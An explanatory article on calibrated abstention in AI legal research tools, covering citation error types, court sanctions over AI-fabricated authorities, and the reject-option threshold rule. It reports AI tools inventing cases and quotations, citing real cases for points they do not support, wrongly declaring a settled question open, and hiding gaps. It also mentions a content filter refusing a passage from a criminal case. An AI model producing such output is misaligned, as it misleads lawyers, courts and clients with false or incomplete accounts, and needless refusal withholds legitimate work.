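# Calibrated abstention in AI tools for legal and regulatory research

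## Invented authorities, gaps and how a legal research tool works

Calibrated abstention is the practice of withholding an answer, or part of one, when the probability that it is right falls below a level set in advance. In legal research, the withheld part is usually an authority, meaning a case, statute, regulation or other legal source cited to support a statement of law. Lawyers, judges and people without lawyers now put legal questions to tools built on large language models, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. Such a tool can return a correctly formatted citation to a case that no court decided, or it can leave a gap where the citation would go.

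*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research products, includes a question about the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The question is whether the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers there to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. One tool might answer yes and cite *Dunmore v. Lakeland Freight Co.*, 1412 F.3d 88, 91 (6th Cir. 2011), a nonexistent case made up for this example, in a series that stops at volume 999. Another tool might state the Act's general duty of reasonable accommodation, link to the section that imposes it, and add, "This search found no Sixth Circuit decision on whether the duty covers the journey to work, so authority is still needed on that point."

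The first reply cites an invented case, so it looks more helpful only until somebody tries to look the case up. Demir, in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), distinguishes the two errors by their consequences: a wrong citation can reach a court filing, while an unnecessary gap means an extra lookup for a lawyer. Even so, if the Sixth Circuit has decided the point and the search missed it, the user has paid for one search and must now run another.

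### The parts of a citation

American court filings follow the Bluebook, a manual of citation style. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). Aves and Shah are the parties. The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series, a reporter being a published series of court decisions. The number 767 is the pincite, the particular page that bears on the point, and the parentheses contain the court and the year. The writer's own sentence contains the proposition, which is the statement of law the writer wants the decision to support, and any quotation from the decision. Citations to statutes and regulations use section numbers instead of page numbers, but they are also attached to a proposition.

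Verma, in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), treats a citation as a representation that the source supports the claim, one that American lawyers have a professional duty to verify before filing. Not every citation makes that representation. In the court opinions and briefs Verma studied, about 70% of citations offered direct support for a legal rule. The rest recorded a case's earlier history or pointed to background or contrary decisions.

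Any part of a citation can be wrong while the others are right, and people made such errors long before language models. In federal appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, Liu and colleagues found a volume number of 216 where the writer meant 276, a party called Shervin instead of Shevin, and a pincite to page 67 for something on page 68. A human slip of this kind usually leaves enough of the citation intact to find the source. A language model working closed-book, using only what it learned in training and no search, has no record to copy from, so nothing guarantees that the volume number it produces belongs to the case name it produces.

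### Five errors and a wider category

Liu and colleagues drew five types of error from filings that courts had criticised, then planted errors of these types in excerpts from briefs to test detection software.

| Error | Example | What is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a litigant without a lawyer cited in Nevada in 2025 | Nothing |
| Mismatched case name | *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | The number leads to a real decision |
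| Wrong pincite | 830 F.3d at 511, where the passage is at 514 | The case and its place in the reporter |
| Misquotation | A sentence about courts' power "to police themselves", absent from the decision it names, *Chambers v. NASCO* | The case, and possibly the legal point |
| Misrepresented content | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words, which the opinion does not discuss | The case exists |

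The researchers made the pincite example by altering a genuine citation. The real filing they mention under that heading gave no page number, and the court warned the lawyer to supply one in future. A single citation can combine several of these errors.

An invented quotation is fabricated authority in the same sense as an invented case, because the quoted text does not exist, even if the law it states is roughly sound. Verma reproduces a filing that quoted *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* on a lawyer's "nondelegable" duty to supervise. The case exists, the citation is accurate, and the sentiment resembles principles discussed in the *Zubulake* decisions, but the quoted words are not in the opinion.

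AI tools can fabricate regulations and rules as well as cases. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, gives the example of a system called Deli_DR, which relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation". The title looks official, but the checking process could not match it to any valid statute, judicial interpretation or regulation. *Hallucination-Free?* reports that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, tested in May 2024, attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules a paragraph that they do not contain.

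The same study also describes the misgrounded citation, which overlaps several categories in the table. This is a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support. The study's example is the statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement is correct, but the case is about something else. The category also includes misrepresented content, decisions from the wrong jurisdiction and decisions that a later court has overruled. In spring 2024 Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis research assistant, presented a rule on vehicle searches from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. A wrong pincite is a borderline case because the decision may support the point even though the cited page does not.

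Misgrounded citations are not rare in court. Demir reports that one public tracker of AI errors lists 2,203 court matters, and that in 933 of them a party cited a real authority for something it does not support. Fabricated and misgrounded citations often appear together. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem widely known. Looking up the case names in a database would expose the ten fabricated cases but not the seven misrepresented ones.

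### From the question to the screen

The main commercial research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the tool first searches a document collection, then has the model write from the passages found. A closed-book model can draw only on its training. It is likely to give the correct year for a landmark case such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, but may well fail for an obscure one. A RAG tool looks up the case and gives the model the record along with the question.

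In outline, the tool takes in the question, searches, picks out passages, drafts a reply from them, checks the draft's citations and displays the result. Vendors' accounts fit this order with variations. LexisNexis (2024) lists a search by both wording and meaning, a boost for recent material, a ranking step, a preference for high-value cases and courts, and a check that the cited cases are real. The middle stages repeat in Deep Research, a newer Westlaw tool. According to Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, the system makes a plan and then searches repeatedly while it builds a synthesis.

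A tool could decline at any of the six stages. At the question stage, it could point out a missing jurisdiction or a false premise. It could also decline if the search returns nothing, or if the passages share the question's vocabulary without answering it. In the commuting example, the search would return decisions about disability and decisions about travel, but none about both. In drafting, the model can leave one sentence without a source and mark it. The citation check can remove or flag anything it fails to match, and the display can withhold a link.

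*Hallucination-Free?* describes one exchange that passed through every stage without the tool declining to answer. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The search apparently matched the word "judge" and a plaintiff named Luther, and the tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision by a different judge. Checking that the cited case exists would not have caught the error. The tool should have declined at the first stage, or at the third, when no passage contained the judge's name.

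Gaps can also mislead when readers can't see them. The researchers noticed that Westlaw's tool stated propositions from overruled cases without a citation. They suspected that it added citations in a second pass and dropped any case carrying a warning flag. The reader then sees a confident sentence with no source, and no sign that anything is missing, where the claim is most likely to be false.

### Forms of abstention

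In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as refusal to answer and treat it as a matter of degree. They represent it as a number r, from 0 (the system answers) to 1 (it refuses outright), that depends on three scores: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well question and reply accord with human values. r is 1 if any score is 0, and 0 if all three scores are 1. In between, the designer chooses how to combine them. The first two scores matter most for legal research. The third can even hinder it by causing refusals that have nothing to do with whether an authority is available. In Demir's October 2026 study, for example, a provider's content filter refused one passage from a criminal case.

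For a legal research tool, the degree of abstention matters less than what the user ends up with. Refusing the whole question is the bluntest form of abstention. It prevents a false citation but also discards every part of the answer that the tool could have supported.

The second reply in the commuting example is narrower, answering the question but leaving one point unsupported. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scores replies part by part in a small pilot on questions whose reference material covers only some parts. Two of the scoring rules carry over well to law. First, Mohammadi counts refusals on safety or policy grounds separately, because otherwise a model that refuses more would look more careful. Second, a hedge does not cancel a claim. This is stricter than the approach of Wen and colleagues, who count "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might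 be..." as partial abstention. The stricter rule suits legal work because somebody can copy a hedged citation into a brief without the hedge.

A third form keeps the citation but flags it as unverified. In *No Surprises*, written for LexisNexis, Wellen (2025) says that Lexis+ AI flags for manual validation any citation it cannot link to a source document, and LexisNexis (2025) tells users to trust only linked citations. LawNext (2026) reported in May on a newer feature that extends such flags to citations that lawyers wrote themselves. The flag means only that a match failed. When court opinions discuss suspect citations, Westlaw's notice describes them as "unverified" and the Lexis notice as "unverifiable", rather than as fake (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

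That caution is right, because many genuine legal citations are hard to check. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from their appellate briefs, and 2,854 of them, about one in ten, were missing from CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Some models treat a citation's absence as proof that it is wrong. In results published in 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of 132 correct citations that CourtListener lacked, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25.0%. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that legal citations were unverifiable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones.

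### "None found" and "none exists"

The last form of abstention is to report that the search found nothing. "I found no authority" describes only the search, so it can be true even if a decision on point exists in a collection the tool did not cover or uses wording the query did not match. The value of the report therefore depends on the collection searched. In 2024 Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI searched only the company's own practice guides, so an empty result from it was weaker evidence that no authority existed than an empty result from a tool with access to the full body of case law.

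"No authority exists" is a claim about the law, and it can be false like any other. It is harder to check than most because there is no cited page to open. Sometimes it is correct, and a lawyer may badly want to make it, for instance to argue that a court is free to decide a question for the first time. Lexis+ AI made an error of this sort in spring 2024. Its answer was that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively ruled on the standard of causation for retaliation claims under the Family and Medical Leave Act, yet it cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.*, which the researchers identify as the controlling decision. Nothing in the answer was invented, but a user could have concluded that a settled question was open.

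A tool that has found nothing therefore does better to report which courts, dates and collection it searched, and what terms it used. The user can then judge whether to look elsewhere. *Hallucination-Free?* gives credit for something close to this on questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case making it theft to absorb sunlight bound for someone's solar panels. It counted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources as a correct answer.

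### Calibration

To decline at the right moments, a tool needs a calibrated estimate of how likely each citation is to be correct. Estimates are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the citations are correct. For example, nine in ten of the citations given a 90% probability should be correct.

Suppose two tools each produce 200 citations, of which 150 are right. Tool A assigns a 90% probability of being right to 100 citations, of which 90 are right, and 60% to the other 100, of which 60 are right, so it is calibrated. Tool B assigns 90% to all 200, but only 75% are right, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A common summary measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, citations are grouped into bands by stated probability. The error is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of citations that are right in each band, weighted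 by the number of citations in the band. It is 0 for tool A and 0.15 for tool B.

Tool C assigns 75% to every citation. It too is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help decide which citations to withhold. A useful estimate must also separate correct citations from wrong ones. If the tools withhold citations rated below 80%, tool C shows none, while tool A shows one hundred, ten of them wrong, and leaves gaps in place of another hundred, sixty of them correct.

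The probability also has to refer to a specific claim. A tool might assign a 99% probability that a case exists and a 60% probability that it supports the sentence citing it. If the tool shows only the 99%, that number can lead the user to file a misgrounded citation even if it is perfectly calibrated.

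## What courts do about invented citations

A lawyer who files an invented or misgrounded citation risks a sanction, which is a court's penalty for misconduct in a case. The court may warn or fine the lawyer, order them to pay the other side's legal fees, remove them from the case or refer them to the body that disciplines lawyers. American federal courts get this power partly from procedural rules, mainly Rule 11 in trial courts and Rule 38 on appeal. They also have inherent authority, a general power to protect their own proceedings that does not depend on a written rule.

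### *Mata v. Avianca*

In 2023 two lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to help them oppose a motion to dismiss an injury claim against the airline Avianca. They later explained that their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. ChatGPT produced decisions such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with quotations and citations to further cases. No court had decided *Varghese*. Chief Judge Elrod, who recounts the episode in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), points out that the invented opinion listed her colleague Judge Patrick Higginbotham as a panel member. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and filed purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

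Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin, Castel found bad faith in "acts of conscious avoidance" and in misleading statements to the court, so the penalty was for defending the citations as well as for filing them.

Castel's ruling included a copy of *Varghese* watermarked as not to be cited. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the text of the fake case and added links to the citations inside it, some of which led to other fake cases. The companies removed the text within a few days, but until then a search of either database could have returned it.

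### The decisions of 2026

Penalties have since grown. On 13 March 2026 the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers over briefs in three appeals from a dispute about a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), Judge Bush counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact, excluding possible typing errors. One citation, to "Jones v. Hamilton Cnty.", gave a volume and page that lead to unrelated Tenth Circuit cases. The brief cited the case as exempting people without lawyers from a sanctions statute. The Sixth Circuit did once decide a case of that name, but it upheld sanctions under that statute.

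The court ordered both lawyers to supply copies of the authorities they had cited, explain how they had checked them and say whether they had used generative AI. They refused, arguing among other things that the order was void because no judge had signed it. The court therefore never found that AI had produced the citations, but it could sanction the lawyers without that finding. Each lawyer had to pay $15,000, an amount Bush justified partly by saying that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate". Together they also had to pay the other side's reasonable legal fees and double its costs for all three appeals, and the court referred them for possible discipline.

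Three weeks later the same court, the Sixth Circuit, decided *United States v. Farris* (2026), in which the briefs cited only real authorities. A court-appointed defence lawyer's staff had uploaded trial documents to CoCounsel, the AI assistant in Westlaw. The lawyer worked on the resulting draft for six hours and filed it under the name "CoCounsel Skill Results". Three quotations did not appear in the sources cited, and two holdings were wrong. In one of these, the brief said the court had reversed a sentencing increase that it had upheld. The lawyer admitted all this and had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career. The court still denied him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. The client had to wait while a new lawyer filed new briefs.

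In *Fletcher*, decided on 18 February, the Fifth Circuit identified 16 invented quotations and five other misstatements in one reply brief. The court ordered counsel to pay $2,500, even though her side had won the appeal six weeks earlier. She had blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", so the judges checked the case summaries on three free websites and found none of the quotations. Judge Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if counsel had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

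Lack of candour also counted against a federal prosecutor in North Carolina, whose brief for the Defense Department misquoted or misdescribed three appeals court decisions. He first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him under oath. He said he had saved another document over his draft and panicked, although the deadline was more than a week away. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, issued on 7 May 2026, the Eastern District of North Carolina publicly reprimanded him but did not fine him. The Justice Department had already fired him, and the judge considered that a heavier loss than the usual fines, citing examples from $1,000 to $6,000.

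On 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, in a ruling that covered much more than invented cases. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the complaint involved five client matters. In one, she cited four cases that do not exist. When a federal judge asked for copies, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and the judge fined her $7,500.

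In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 over 21 fabricated citations and quotations. It held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally "read and verified", a rule that Bush adopted in *Whiting*. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. The claim, against a London council, had relied on five non-existent cases, and the court referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators.

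### What sets the size of the penalty

The number of false citations is a poor guide to the penalty. Justice Fisher compared earlier cases in *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (2026), a New York foreclosure appeal. Citing three non-existent cases had led to a $500 penalty in Connecticut and only a warning in New York. Two law firms in California had to pay a total of $31,100 over two non-existent authorities and nine incorrect citations. The lawyer in *LeTennier* was fined $5,000 for submitting at least 23 fabricated cases.

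Fisher attributed the spread to several factors, including whether the lawyer admitted the error, showed remorse or carried on after a warning. In *LeTennier*, more than half of the fake cases came after the other side pointed out the first ones. By contrast, the *Fivehouse* judge mentioned an assistant federal public defender who reported the invented cases in her own memorandum and was simply allowed to file a corrected version.

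A corrected brief has to fix the false statement of law as well as the invented quotation. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute in which counsel admitted using AI and refiled the brief the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but still described the cases inaccurately.

Fines are often the smaller part of what lawyers have to pay for citing invented cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that a law firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found the fake citations. Fines were also rising. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge gave the usual range as $1,500 to $5,000, and that December a court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500. Some courts also remove the lawyer from the case. Law360's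 *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs.

Judges disagree about whether a penalty is needed. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a creditor's lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". Judge Hamilton dissented and would have imposed sanctions.

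### How many cases, and whose

The best-known count comes from Charlotin's database. It listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, according to Demir, and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Robert also gives quarterly totals, which fall from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which may be right, but late entries could also account for some of the fall. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government reported that the database held 712 decisions. By October 2026 it contained 939 from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions after the year ended. If the total for the third quarter of 2026 grows in the same proportion, it will exceed the first quarter's present total.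 The figures also lag behind changes in the tools, because a decision may come months after the filing it criticises.

Most of the filers have no lawyer. At the start of June 2026 the database contained 1,058 American cases, and UNC Law Library reports that about 60% involved self-represented litigants and 40% involved lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) also reports that self-represented filers are the majority worldwide.

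The lawyers caught submitting invented citations mostly work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025 in which a lawyer was responsible. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Small practices are very common among American lawyers, so these shares do not show that their lawyers make the mistake more often than others. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (June 2026) also found that chatbots were the most common source.

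All these figures describe errors that someone caught and a court then wrote about. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Other counts use different criteria. In the first week of June 2026, Lexis had attached its warning about suspect citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, while Charlotin listed 1,058 cases. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 cases in October, but *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

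False citations can also get past a court. While examining earlier filings in *LeTennier*, the judges found that a motion that had already been granted cited non-existent cases.

Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides the documented American cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since January 2023 and arrives at a rate of about one in 41,000 in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. Clio warns that the true number is almost certainly higher. The 40 million also include many cases in which nobody used AI or wrote a brief, so the rate is a poor measure of how often an AI-assisted brief contains a false citation.

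### Failure to read and verify

The tools in these cases range from a free chatbot to a professional research product, and in *Whiting* the court never learned whether a tool had been used. The lawyers were liable because they had signed filings citing authorities they had not checked. The Sixth Circuit wrote in *Farris* that the duties of competence and candour apply "no matter the tools attorneys use", and that caution is needed even with products from trusted legal technology companies. The same problem came before a federal court in Brooklyn on 2 October 2026, in *Mercante v. Tarzia*. Demir reports that the person who wrote the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

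Lawyers also remain responsible for work they delegate. Fisher compared AI output to the work of a paralegal or an intern, which a lawyer must also check. In *Farris*, the lawyer relied on staff to supervise the AI draft, and the court held that this fell short of his obligations.

A sound legal point does not help a lawyer who cites an invented case. The *Fivehouse* judge accepted that the prosecutor's legal contentions were valid, so he thought inherent authority fitted the case better than Rule 11, which concerns whether a contention has support in law. Bush rejected the idea that real authority for a proposition makes up for a fake case cited alongside it.

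Courts differ more on the lawyer's state of mind. Rule 38 requires no intent, so even an inadvertently frivolous appeal can lead to an order for fees and costs. In the Sixth Circuit, sanctions under inherent authority require bad faith or something close to it, and the *Whiting* court relied partly on the lawyers' refusal to explain themselves. In *Fivehouse*, a judge in the Eastern District of North Carolina came close to treating the failure to check as deliberate in itself. The prosecutor said he had meant to verify the draft, but the judge answered that the prosecutor had chosen to use AI and had told an assistant to file the result, at a time when invented authority was a foreseeable outcome. The judge also relied on the prosecutor's evasive answers, so it is unclear whether the failure to check would have been enough without them.

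*LeTennier* bears most directly on calibration. At oral argument, counsel estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. Even if that were true, Fisher wrote, it would be "simply unacceptable by any measure of candor". A 90% probability from a perfectly calibrated tool is therefore no defence when the citation turns out to be wrong. A lawyer can use the probability to decide which citations to check most closely, but under *Noland* must read every authority anyway. If the tool leaves out its doubtful citations, the lawyer has fewer false leads to read and is less exposed if the checking is careless.

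### New rules

Courts reached these results under rules written before generative AI, and some judges see no need for new ones. The Fifth Circuit proposed that everyone filing a document certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the plan after receiving thirteen comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required accuracy. Several states have moved to add new rules. The table shows the position in California and Texas as Demir reported it in October 2026, and in Florida as UNC Law Library reported it in June.

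| Measure | Applies to | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Rule of Court 10.430 | Courts | Adopt a policy on generative AI that addresses hallucinated output | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| State Bar of California proposal | Lawyers | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Comment period closed 6 August 2026; not yet adopted |
| Supreme Court of Texas proposal | Anyone signing a filing | Represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval 26 June 2026 |
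| Florida Supreme Court amendment | Court filings | Verify that the authorities identified exist and are accurately cited | Adopted late May 2026 |

The California rule covers courts because judges have made the same mistake. Charlotin's database includes judges' orders. The other three measures concern the authorities a filing contains, so a brief that omits an important case could comply with all of them.

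### What a gap can cost

None of the courts above punished a lawyer for leaving a proposition without a citation. Rule 11 allows a lawyer to make a nonfrivolous argument for extending or changing the law, and the lawyer can say openly that no decision yet supports it. But a missing authority can lose an argument or a whole case, and that kind of loss seldom appears in a sanctions order, so sanctions alone understate the harm of omitting an authority.

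American courts largely decide the case the parties present. Bush cites the Supreme Court's statement that judges rely "on the parties to frame the issues for decision". In *LeTennier*, the client appealed against three orders, but his opening brief did not challenge two of them, so the court treated those two appeals as abandoned. Omitting an authority is less serious than omitting an argument, because the judge or the other side may supply the missing case. But a lawyer whose tool finds no support for a point may decide not to raise it.

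Omitting a decision that hurts the client is a separate problem. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require a lawyer to tell the court about directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has not. This duty covers only authority the lawyer knows about, so a lawyer whose tool missed the case has not broken it. The lawyer may still have violated the duty of competence, which includes thoroughness and preparation. On appeal, disregarding clear authority against the appellant's position can also make the appeal frivolous under Rule 38, which, as Bush notes, does not depend on intent. A lawyer who relied on the Lexis+ AI answer that treated a settled Eleventh Circuit question as open could have faced these problems.

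A single threshold for withholding citations seems wrong for legal research. If a tool estimates only a 40% chance that a case supports the user's argument, leaving the case out and marking the gap does little harm. If it estimates a 40% chance that a case defeats the argument, it should show the case and label it as doubtful. Reading an irrelevant case takes a few minutes, but if the tool omits a relevant one, the user may first hear of it from the other side.

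Clients can also sue over inadequate work. The suspended Ohio lawyer owed $7,500 for the four invented cases and $625,000 to former clients who had won a malpractice claim over a roofing dispute. Failing a client can therefore cost a lawyer far more than the typical fine for false authorities. But Court News Ohio does not link the malpractice judgment to a missing citation, so it can't be used to estimate what one would cost.

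The harm a gap does also depends on who has to fill it. A lawyer with a full Westlaw subscription can follow up a note that authority is still needed. The lawyers in *Mata* said they lacked access to the federal cases they needed, and a self-represented litigant may have only free databases, which Liu and colleagues found lack some genuine decisions. For such people the gap may stay open, but a tool that fills it with an invented case leaves them worse off, since they are also less able to detect the invention. Demir similarly notes of the cost ratio k (the number of unnecessary reviews that one wrong citation is judged to equal) that someone drafting a first motion alone and a firm filing an appellate brief face different stakes.

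In a footnote in *Whiting*, Bush quotes earlier rulings to the effect that AI tools are more likely to hallucinate when little or no authority satisfies the request, as when a lawyer asks for a citation to back an unsupported principle. In such cases, the most useful result is sometimes that the search found no support. A lawyer who learns this before filing can look further, argue openly for a change in the law, or advise the client to drop the point.

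## When to cite and when to decline under the reject-option rule

When a search turns up a possible authority, the tool must either cite it or leave a gap. The standard rule for that choice is much older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest work on the subject. Chow studied pattern-recognition machines that could reject an input when its classification was uncertain and leave it to a person.

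The rule needs three costs. Suppose that a right citation costs nothing, a gap costs 1 (one review by a person) and a wrong citation costs k. If the citation has probability p of being right, it has probability 1 − p of being wrong, so citing it costs k(1 − p) on average. Leaving a gap costs 1 whatever p is. Citing is therefore cheaper when k(1 − p) < 1, which rearranges to

p > 1 − 1/k.

The right-hand side is the threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule on a scale where an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The machine then rejects when its highest probability is 1 − c or less, so c equals 1/k. The table applies the rule to a citation with an 85% chance of being right.

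| k | Threshold | Average cost of citing at 85% | Cost of a gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | Cite |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 | Cite |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 | Leave a gap |

At k = 1 the tool never gains by declining, since even a citation with a 1% chance of being right has a slightly lower expected loss than a review. The formula also gives the k implied by a tool's threshold. A vendor whose tool cites anything above 60% confidence is treating a wrong citation as 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary review, even if no one at the company chose that ratio.

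Even a right citation has a cost, because a lawyer has to read every authority before filing it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a ratio that includes this cost. The tool should decline when the chance of error exceeds (cost of a gap − cost of a right citation) / (cost of a wrong citation − cost of a right citation). If reading a right authority costs half a review and k is 5, the ratio is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11, and the confidence threshold for citing rises from 0.8 to 0.89.

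The threshold needs to be lower for decisions that might defeat the client's argument. If withholding a correct authority adds a loss of m, the average loss from declining is 1 + mp, and the threshold becomes (k − 1)/(k + m). With k and m both at 10, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

The rule assumes that the tool's estimate of p is accurate. The first two tools from the earlier calibration example each have 150 right citations out of 200. Tool A, which is calibrated, cites the 100 authorities it rates at 90% and leaves 100 gaps. Ten of its citations are wrong, so with k = 5 its total loss is 5 × 10 + 100 = 150. Tool B rates everything at 90%, cites all 200 and gets 50 wrong, for a loss of 250, which is more than the 200 it would have incurred by citing nothing. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when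 the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. A research tool that overestimates the accuracy of its citations to state regulations but not to federal cases could use a higher threshold for the regulations.

Chow's 1970 paper also gives the rate at which additional gaps reduce errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) presents a version in which the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the penalty for a rejection, here 1/k. As a tool raises its threshold from zero, the first gaps replace citations that are nearly all wrong. Once the threshold reaches 0.9, it takes about ten more gaps to prevent one more wrong citation, and at 0.99 about a hundred.

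### Ten citations on a risk–coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced the term "selective classification" for prediction with an option to decline. They describe a system by its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its selective risk (the error rate among those answers). The table ranks ten hypothetical citations, one per question, by the tool's stated probability. Each row shows the result if the tool cites everything down to that row and declines the rest.

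| Stated probability | Outcome | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.91 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.86 | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.82 | Right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.55 | Right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

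The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With a threshold of 0.8, the tool cites seven of the ten authorities, one of them wrong, and withholds the other three, one of them right. If a wrong citation counts five times as much as a gap (k = 5), the total loss is 8, compared with 15 for citing all ten.

With a threshold of 0.9, the tool cites only five, and three of its five gaps are unnecessary. Selective risk rises from 14% to 20% because the stricter threshold removes two correct citations and keeps the wrong one, which was rated at 92%. Even at k = 10, for which 0.9 is the correct threshold, a threshold of 0.8 would have reduced the cost from 15 to 13. This is bad luck and not a fault in the rule, since the expected costs based on the stated probabilities were 7.6 for the 0.9 threshold and 8.8 for the 0.8 threshold. Ten citations are far too few to choose a threshold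 from.

A perfect ranking would put the three wrong citations at the bottom, so the tool could cite seven authorities without an error. With the ranking in the table, it can cite only three. Requiring a guarantee of zero error can reduce that number further. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, for one common type of classifier, a system can guarantee zero error on some data only by rejecting everything.

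### From one citation to a whole brief

A brief contains many citations, and one invented case is enough to bring a sanction. Suppose a brief has twenty citations, each with a 98% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If each citation has a 90% chance of being right, which is the threshold for k = 10, that chance falls to 12%.

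For a brief with twenty citations to have a 95% chance of being free of errors, each citation's probability of being correct must be the twentieth root of 0.95, or about 99.7%. Under Chow's rule, that threshold corresponds to a k of about 390. A lawyer who judges the brief as a whole is therefore using, possibly without noticing, a much larger k than one who weighs each citation separately.

Errors in a real brief are unlikely to be independent. The fabricated cases in *Mata* came from the same chatbot and the same pair of lawyers. When errors cluster, more briefs are error-free for a given average error rate, but the others contain several errors. Without assuming independence, we can say only that a brief with twenty citations, each 98% likely to be correct, has at most a 20 × 2% = 40% chance of containing an error. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of no errors then requires each citation to be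 99.75% likely to be correct, which is close to the figure above.

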